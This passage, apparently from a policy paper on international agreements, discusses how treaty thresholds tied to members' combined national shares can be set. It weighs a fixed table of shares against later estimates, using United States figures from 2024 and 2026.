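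Treaty drafters can avoid most of this by choosing a threshold far from the combined share of any likely group of members. They could also write a table of national shares into the agreement and use it regardless of later estimates. A fixed table settles which shares count legally, but it soon goes out of date. A table drawn up at the end of 2024 would have given the United States 60 to 63 per cent, too little to meet a 70 per cent threshold alone, but by June 2026 its share was 72 per cent.
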